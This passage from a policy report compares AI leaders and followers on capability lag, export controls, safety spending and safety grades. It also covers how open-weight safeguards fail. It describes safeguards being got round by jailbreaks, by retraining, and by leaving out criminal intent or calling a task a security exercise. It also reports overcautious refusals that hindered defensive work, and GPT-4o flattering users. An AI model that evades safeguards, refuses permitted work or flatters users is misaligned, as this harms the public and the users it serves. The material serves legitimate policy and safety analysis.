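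Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro in late October. It scored 65.7 on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. 佘 considers this the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, and Moonshot attributes K3's earlier improvement to its own changes in model design. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved or found a way around them.

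Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, The Decoder reported. Fable was probably available too briefly for its outputs to explain much of K3's ability. According to Raschka, Fable 5 became available around 9 June. Anthropic switched it off for everyone in response to a US government order on 12 June, and the controls lasted about three weeks. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so it would have had a few days in June and about two weeks in July to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That might be enough for a late stage of training, and older Claude models may have been available throughout.

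The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but little hacking. A model trained on them could match Claude on general tests but do badly on ExploitBench. If so, a leading lab's filters against misuse also slow its followers' progress in hacking.

That delay would probably be short. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 directly to find flaws, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks less than five months after K3's poor result. Lambert calls distillation helpful but "not a panacea", and does not expect new limits on it to determine how close open models stay.

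### Chips and money

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the controls limit Chinese companies' computing but did not stop DeepSeek from building competitive models, since developers can also improve their algorithms. The controls may also fail to keep restricted chips from Chinese companies. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to one such chip, Nvidia's GB300.

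If chips alone determined the lag, a sevenfold shortage would put Chinese developers about 21 months behind, assuming that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. They are only a few months behind on most tests. A country's share of chips is a crude measure of what its best developers can use, but the difference is too large for that to explain it fully.

Chip controls could matter more in the future because serving customers and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, both use a lot of computing power. Lambert expects leading labs to benefit from having many customers use tools such as Claude Code and Codex for real work, because the labs can learn from that use. A follower with few chips has to choose between training its next model and serving the users who could help improve it.

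Lambert also expects Chinese open-weight developers to face funding difficulties before others do, possibly by late 2026, and the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. Lambert's forecasting record is mixed, as he admits he was surprised that the closed labs' larger computing budgets had not already given them a growing lead. K3.1 Pro was released too early to test the prediction.

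### Export controls on models

A government can control exports of a closed model because one company decides who uses it. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. According to the security company Corgea, the government lifted the controls after complaints that they mostly gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up.

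No comparable order could withdraw K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot no longer controls the copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. Before publication, a government can restrict the chips a developer needs for training or require a licence to send unpublished weights abroad. After publication, it can forbid companies under its jurisdiction to host the model or sell products based on it. Such a ban would make the model less convenient to use, but criminals could still run their own copies or rent servers abroad.

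Some US officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and an industry campaign opposed the restrictions. Tech Policy Press published an argument that a ban would be a terrible idea but that developers of open models should have to reduce the risks of their products. Such a requirement would affect American developers more than Chinese ones, unless Chinese companies had to meet it to sell in the United States.

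Just Security published a related warning that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow Chinese progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Raschka's measurements support the second claim. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind China's K3.1 Pro, so people who lost access to American open models could switch to a stronger Chinese one.

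Lambert thinks bans on open models are impossible to enforce in practice. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of customers, so if one country forbids the release of open models, another can pay to train one and release it. Governments might still delay the spread of these models if the few countries able to train them all agreed to restrict them. A ban by the United States alone would have little effect while the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

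### Whether developers will keep publishing

Beijing has more influence over the current leaders in open weights, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the proposal as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would offer simpler licences for open-source exports. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but the government would gain a legal way to delay or stop the export of a particular model. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according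 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the proposal.

Some companies have chosen to hold back models. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, and Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The paper also describes a quiet year at Mistral, whose models six national AI projects had used for all or part of their work. But Alibaba later promised to publish a much larger model, Meta released Muse Spark Open, and Amazon published Ergo in December. So far there is no clear trend towards withholding models, but only a handful of companies publish models this capable, so a few decisions could change that.

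If the best followers stopped publishing their weights, the measured lag of open-weight models would grow even though the followers were no further behind. Misuse might become harder if those companies monitored their users, but people who had already downloaded K3.1 Pro would keep a model that matches Mythos 5 at hacking.

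## How unevenly safety effort is spread

A lag of a few months would matter less if followers worked as hard on safety as the leading labs do. Most of the evidence suggests that they don't. No AI developer is known to publish a safety budget, so nobody can compare spending directly. The available measures are one lab's figures for computing power, two rough counts of staff, a count of publications and a set of grades.

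### Money and computing power

Company accounts don't separate safety from other work. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. A safety researcher's salary counts as staff, and the chips for a safety experiment count as research computing, so the breakdown can't show how much any of the three companies spends on safety.

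Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is a likely place to find a safety budget, because a company that plans to sell shares to the American public has to describe its finances in detail. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten takeaways from the filing, including $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. None of the ten mentions a safety budget, though a list that short could easily omit one. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

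Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report, among other things, how they divide their computing power. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that, by Anthropic's figures, about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research. The share was about 12% when counting only the research work that AI itself did.

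Anthropic considers these shares conservative because they leave out work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the computing that runs safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a frontier model, so a lab could devote a much larger share of its staff than of its chips to safety. The figures cover one week at one lab, and IT之家 notes that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks.

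The 6% figure gives a rough upper limit in dollars. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Much of that serves customers. If all of it had gone into AI research, 6% would be $2.4 billion a year, so safety research as Anthropic defines it probably used less than that. If the share stayed at 6% while the research budget quadrupled every year, spending on safety research would also quadruple every year.

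Human attention is much scarcer than computing power. In August 2026 Anthropic's automated monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 20,000 of them (0.002%). A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a person. More computing power would let Anthropic flag more transcripts, but people would still have to read the worst ones.

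### Staff

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of safety staff at the big AI companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The number usually attached to the column comes from an unsigned summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. That number is consistent with Olson's estimate, since 373 people would fit on a large airliner, but the summary is weak support for an exact figure.

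Mentat points out that the column's counting method is undisclosed. "Safety" could cover alignment research, attacks on a company's own models, handling abuse reports, or policy work, and a company that counts all four will look much better than one that counts only the first.

Safety effort also varies widely around the average for the four companies. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, xAI had more than a third as much computing power as OpenAI. If the staff figures are right, xAI had 1% to 1.5% as many safety staff as OpenAI.

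*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) looked beyond the labs and estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The staff count for each organisation was the author's intuitive guess, informed by its team page, LinkedIn and publications.

This survey lists 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Together they make up only a tenth of the field. The UK's AISI has 75 people on the list, more than any lab. Most people working on AI safety may therefore be outside the leading labs, even if most of the money is inside them. Lab researchers have far more computing power, and the labs also fund some outside research.

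The survey lists nobody at xAI, Mistral, Amazon or any Chinese developer, though it includes a few non-company Chinese groups, such as a ten-person team at Peking University. Some of these companies do have safety staff. Future of Life Institute reviewers credited Alibaba, for example, with two safety teams.

For OpenAI, one count gives 15 technical staff and the other about 200 safety staff. Hiring over a few months is unlikely to explain the gap. The survey counted only teams that work full time on advancing technical safety. Readers objected that its figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too low, and its author accepted that they might be.

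If the three leading labs have about 370 safety staff, all doing technical work, the estimate of technical safety staff worldwide rises from about 600 to about 890, and the labs' share from 14% to 42%. Neither total includes people whose work reduces the risk but isn't called AI safety, such as the Mozilla programmers who fix flaws in Firefox.

The number of safety staff is growing much more slowly than computing budgets. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff increase by 21% a year. That is probably too low, because the calculation assumes every organisation has always been its present size. Comparison with the same author's 2022 estimate of 400 people in total would imply growth of about 40% a year, though part of that increase comes from organisations the earlier count missed. Even 40% is far below the fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's spending on computing.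 Automated researchers like those Chen and colleagues tested could make up some of the difference, at least for problems that already have good tests.

### Publications

A January 2026 count of publications from the three leading labs found that the share of safety work rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The count covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Gemini model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. Because the count includes only these three labs, it cannot be used to compare them with the labs that follow them.

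The author doubts that the result measures effort. A short blog post counts as much as a long paper, and a lab that starts promoting its products more will appear to have cut its safety research. The margins of error for the three labs also overlapped, or nearly did.

Critics found larger problems with the count. It left out a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research, and one reader listed fifteen missing items. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models, which makes its safety share look small. The most damaging objection is that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If they publish safety work more freely, a count of publications will overstate how much of their research is on safety.

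Publications are a better guide to spillover because a follower can reuse only what it can read. The total amount of useful published work matters here, not its share of a lab's output.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's index allows the broadest comparison between leaders and followers. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The indicators fall into six domains:

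- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities
- current harms, including models' results on safety benchmarks
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, or preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They graded companies against a fixed standard, regardless of size or location. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

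| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | – |

The leading labs' scores hardly changed between the two editions, while scores fell for four of the five followers graded in both. The gap between the leaders' average score and that of those five followers grew from 1.28 points to 1.48.

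Some of that change could come from the index itself. Two of the Future of Life Institute's eight December reviewers did not return in the summer, and one new reviewer joined. The institute also added two indicators to the current-harms domain, on serious incidents and on military use. But the new indicators cannot explain DeepSeek's fall, because its drop from D+ to D− in current harms lowers its overall score by only about 0.1. DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F in both risk assessment and governance.

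### What a low grade shows

A low grade from the Future of Life Institute can mean that a company does little about safety or that it publishes little about what it does. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell which. It also cannot verify companies' claims or see how much they spend to protect their model weights.

Changes in Meta's and xAI's scores suggest that disclosure matters a good deal. Meta's score rose when it answered the institute's survey in 2026, after not answering for the December edition, while xAI's fell by half a point when it stopped answering. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and the answers also supply evidence for others. But Z.ai's score fell even though it answered both times.

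Scores for Chinese companies depend heavily on the evidence reviewers had. In risk assessment, which relies on what developers disclose about their tests, all three leading labs got a C+, while Z.ai and Alibaba got an F. In current harms, where reviewers could also use benchmark results, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Z.ai and Alibaba got a C−. The two Chinese companies may be doing more safety work than they disclose. Or Chinese content rules may have made their models behave better in ordinary use without leading anyone to test them for catastrophic dangers. Meta shows the opposite pattern, ranking fourth overall but getting only a D− for current harms.

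Other indicators have little to do with safety effort. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could refuse to endorse the call even if it spent billions on safety.

Closed developers do not always get better grades than open ones. xAI keeps most of its weights private, yet it scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, which publish many of theirs. A closed developer can still neglect to monitor its users, so anyone who looks only at open-weight models will miss some of the neglected safety work.

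The index also leaves out several important followers. The Future of Life Institute chose companies partly from a ranking of models in April 2026 and did not grade Moonshot, MiniMax or Amazon. The developers of the strongest Chinese and the strongest American open-weight models in December therefore have no grade.

The scores also can't be converted into amounts of effort. Anthropic's 2.66 is about four times xAI's 0.65, but that doesn't mean Anthropic works four times as hard. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, so by the reviewers' standard they all do too little. The grades support the assumption that followers generally do less than leaders, but they don't include the dollar figures needed for the invented example.

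### Whom laws and pledges cover

Legal duties could make followers do more safety work, but only if the law applies to them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. California's main duties have the same revenue threshold, and its law covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

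Alibaba, Amazon, Meta and xAI's parent company all have revenue far above the $500 million threshold. xAI, which has one of the worst grades among American companies, therefore has legal duties in both states. Z.ai and MiniMax each had revenue well below the threshold in 2025, which puts them outside California's main duties for 2026, however capable their models are. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a developer's models are.

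Fixed computing thresholds also become less effective as software improves. If better software cuts the computing needed for a given capability threefold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in early 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later. A later developer could then reach the same capability while staying well below California's threshold.

The European Union's AI Act covers more of the developers behind the leading labs, because it applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based and has no minimum revenue. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. On paper, a powerful open-weight model from a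 Chinese start-up has much the same duties as a closed one from Google.

Enforcing those duties against foreign followers will be harder. According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines and market restrictions matter less to a company with few European customers.

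Many followers also stay out of voluntary agreements. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to sign, or consider signing, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. Companies that sign pledges don't always do what they promised. Mistral and Z.ai (then known as Zhipu) joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which included a commitment to publish a safety framework. The reviewers found in 2026 that neither had published one.

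The White House scheme for reviewing hacking risk is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Chinese rules on generative AI are binding, but they apply mainly to services offered to the public in mainland China. They cover Chinese companies that trail the leading labs when those companies operate at home, but they don't protect people elsewhere from misuse by someone who downloads the weights. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to these rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by the voluntary documents common in the United States and Europe.

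The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is narrower still. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had joined. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. Neither the United States nor China had joined.

| Rule or pledge | Developers it covers | Followers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, main duties | Those above both the revenue and computing thresholds | Z.ai and MiniMax in 2026, on revenue |
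| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Smaller companies, whatever their models can do |
| EU AI Act | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU | None with a systemic-risk model on the EU market, though some duties don't apply to weaker open models |
| White House scheme | Developers of certain closed models that volunteer | Developers of open-weight models, for those models |
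| Chinese rules on generative AI | Those offering public services in mainland China | Those without such services, including most Western developers |
| Paris Call | Ten companies that signed | Meta and other companies that did not sign |

The American state laws and the Paris Call mostly cover companies that are already large or willing. Among the measures in the table, only the EU's law both covers foreign followers broadly and imposes duties aimed at catastrophic risk, so a lot depends on how firmly the Commission enforces it.

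### How much would be worth spending

Spreading safety effort more evenly would not help enough if the total is far too small. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones bases his estimate on the value people place on small reductions in their own risk of death, which for Americans implies roughly $10 million per life saved. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person.

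If the danger is spread over twenty years, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

That simple calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones therefore builds a model in which spending may remove only part of it and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In most of the cases Jones considers, the best amount to spend is still at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, even if future generations are given no weight.

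Known spending on safety research appears to be far smaller than Jones's figure. If each of the three leading labs spent $2.4 billion a year on computing for safety research, the upper limit for Anthropic, and each of the 1,100 people in the field survey cost $1 million, the total would be about $8.3 billion, less than 3% of that figure. This leaves out monitoring, safety filters and society's defences, but they would have to cost about 35 times that total to make up the difference.

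The weakest part of the estimate is the size of the risk. Someone who puts it at 0.01% instead of 1% would get a hundredth of the simple figure, or about $17 billion a year. That is still about twice the generous estimate of current spending, but that figure is right only if the money could eliminate the risk entirely. If the money could remove only half the risk, spending more than about $8.5 billion a year would not be worthwhile.

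The field also could not spend $300 billion a year any time soon. At $500,000 per person, that would pay for 600,000 people, more than 500 times the number in the survey. If spending rose quickly, much of the increase would have to go to computing power and to work that large institutions already support, such as developing vaccines, replacing old hospital equipment and fixing software.

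## Whether safeguards reach followers' models and stay there

More money for safety would take years to produce trained people and finished research, so a lot depends on how far existing safety work spreads. A leading lab's research can lower the risk from a follower's model only if the follower builds the resulting safeguard into the model and the safeguard keeps working once other people have the model. Followers adopt some safeguards, particularly ones that protect their own customers. Their safeguards for people other than their customers are mostly weak, and nobody has yet shown how to make such safeguards last in a large model with published weights.

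### What followers' models refuse

In August 2026 SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, The Next Web reported. That much caution can also hinder defensive work, as Hugging Face had found in July when closed models would not help it investigate a break-in.

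CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and gave them to the model both on their own and with 30 published jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both cases. The most effective of the jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

The model behaved differently when it worked as an agent and nobody mentioned a criminal purpose. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns to build an attack on a known browser flaw, and it never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a one in eighteen chance of refusing none of the ten. The difference in framing may explain why SaferAI saw no refusals and CAISI saw many in other tests. If refusals depend on the user stating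 a criminal purpose, criminals can avoid them by not stating it.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how fully, so an answer that counted against GLM-5.2 could have been wrong.

GLM-5.2 did best against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 published attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

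This pattern fits the commercial incentives described earlier. A company that lets an agent read its email will pay for one that strangers can't hijack, but the victims of an exploit are not Z.ai's customers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the same weakness as GLM-5.2. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks. Their test can't be used to compare K3's refusals with those of the American models, because the American models ran without their system-level safeguards.

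Closed models can also have weak refusals. For its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected models' scores on five safety tests, where the best possible score is 1. The models' scores differed most on HarmBench, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests. Nearly all the models refused the plainly harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests.

| Model | Weights | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Average of five tests |
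|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

A closed follower's model scored lowest, and Google's model did no better on HarmBench than Meta's open one. All six models are now old, and the benchmark did not cover Z.ai or Alibaba. But the scores suggest that basic refusals had spread to nearly every developer by 2025, while only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted harder requests.

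### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model is the best evidence that a follower can become more careful. When the company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner is not a neutral source, because Concordia AI wrote its risk framework for open models with Z.ai.

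Z.ai was cautious because, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" in the later stages of training. It gave vetted security partners access to the most sensitive exploit features in controlled conditions, and said it had added safeguards that reject malicious requests but allow legitimate defensive testing. OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restriction was temporary, while those of OpenAI and Anthropic have no planned end date.

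It is harder to establish what Z.ai tested. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Z.ai's partners in adversarial trials as researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security groups, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials produced a list of 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. The list is good evidence that the model can find bugs, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help a criminal. Z.ai published the list on the day it announced the delay, so this work came before the extra two weeks.

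Z.ai described those two weeks as a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card lists scores on three hacking benchmarks but no refusal rates, jailbreak results or other safety tests, so readers can't tell whether the evaluation changed the model. The delay may have been eleven days rather than two weeks, because Z.ai announced the release on 28 August but noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the published weights to 25 August.

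GLM-5.2 was released under the permissive MIT licence. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly identical, but companies whose corporate group has revenue above $10 billion a year must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause could lead the largest cloud companies to monitor their customers more closely, though it also gives Z.ai some control over its biggest potential competitors in hosting. Smaller hosts and anyone who runs a private copy are exempt.

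Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence while still holding back the main model. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the main model. The model card gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear how much its release undercut the delay of the main model.

A month after the main release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so an independent repeat would be useful. But GLM-5.3 also built attacks on Firefox for researchers at Epoch AI after they described the work as a security exercise.

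The delay shows that a follower facing strong competition will sometimes wait for safety reasons, but the resulting safeguards seem to have been weak even before anyone altered the model.

### Why refusal training does not bind someone with the weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model after publication, Axios reported. Better refusal training would not have given Z.ai that control.

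A model is first trained on an enormous body of text. Refusal training then adjusts its weights so that it tends to decline certain requests, but mostly leaves in place what it has already learned. Customers of a hosted service can try to get past the refusals only through the text they send. Someone who has the weights can change the model itself, for instance by training it further, without the developer finding out. Filters that run alongside the model give even less protection against someone with the weights, who can run the model without them.

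In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues survey what might work better. The 22 researchers come from universities, non-profits, companies and the UK's AISI. They report that people have already trained and shared thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, so a criminal doesn't need the skill to alter a model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only in its original form, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

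People can undo any safeguard with enough further training on enough data, so Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make this too much trouble. They estimate that even if a model's safeguards withstand thousands of steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove them. Each of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing, so removing such safeguards would add a few per cent to the cost. Finding suitable training data might be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody knows how much harder.

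Licences do little to make up for missing or removed safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* notes that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. An attacker then has to add that knowledge instead of uncovering it.

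The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), led by O'Brien, who also worked on the survey. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. For defences added after training, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

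Casper and colleagues describe several limits to filtering. The filters also removed many harmless documents, which could make a model worse at ordinary biology. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if given a document containing the answer. Many models can now search the web, so gaps in their own knowledge may matter less than they once did. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and the same may be true of models, but the survey found no direct test of this in large ones.

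A separate group of researchers also found filtering ineffective in a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering, so it is hard to tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Larger models may also learn more from each example, so they might need stricter filters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

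How long a safeguard lasts also depends on the kind of danger it targets. The evidence so far suggests that developers can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field more durably than knowledge of a very narrow topic or a tendency such as toxic speech. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Moonshot, for example, says it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro, but AISI still found the model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. The cut may have been too small, or the model may have learned to hack from ordinary programming.

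The timing of data filtering is a practical problem for followers. A developer has to filter the data before the long first stage of training, and may discover only at the end that the filter did not work. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvements came from later training. To add this safeguard, Z.ai would have had to train a new base model, which it could not have done during a two-week delay.

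### Making models resist retraining

When a model has already learned something dangerous, some researchers use "unlearning" methods to try to erase the knowledge or make it unusable. Others imitate an attacker during training. They repeatedly retrain the model to misbehave, then adjust it so that the retraining works less well.

Attackers have consistently undone the leading methods for making safeguards hard to remove within dozens of training steps. Developers of new defences often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other teams usually break them with far fewer. Casper and colleagues think one reason is that each defence prepares the model for only a narrow class of attacks. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, so a follower competing on benchmark scores has little reason to use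 them.

Another idea is to teach the model false information about a dangerous procedure, so that anyone who gets past its refusals receives useless instructions. So far, the model doesn't reliably give the false information when users ask in different ways, and the training can also affect its answers about related subjects.

Combining methods might help. In one experiment, an unlearning technique stopped a model from using dangerous documents supplied to it, while filtering the training data did not. But further training could undo the unlearning, and no known method withstands both further training and attacks that supply dangerous documents.

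Developers also seldom check how easily others could alter their models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had tried retraining it for harmful purposes before release and reported the results. Without such tests, a developer can publish a model that reliably refuses harmful requests until someone spends a few minutes altering it.

A developer could also publish only part of a model and run the rest on its own servers. This would preserve some control but slow the model down, and outsiders may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Publishing an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help is further off, because existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while the strongest open-weight models have trillions. Casper and colleagues see these methods as steps toward a full release, with each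 step letting a developer watch how people use the model and adjust its plans. Z.ai's restricted access for security partners was a simple version of this gradual approach.

### Closed models fail too

Closed models' safeguards can also be defeated, so an altered open-weight model should be compared with a closed model that has been attacked too. FAR.AI found jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a 2026 study found that all the frontier models it tested were highly vulnerable to determined attackers, with safe responses falling below 6% in the worst cases. Some companies also let customers train closed models further through a hosted service, and researchers have used such services to weaken the models' safeguards.

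A developer can roll back a faulty model only if it controls every copy. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 shows 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, and Z.ai cannot recall any of these copies.

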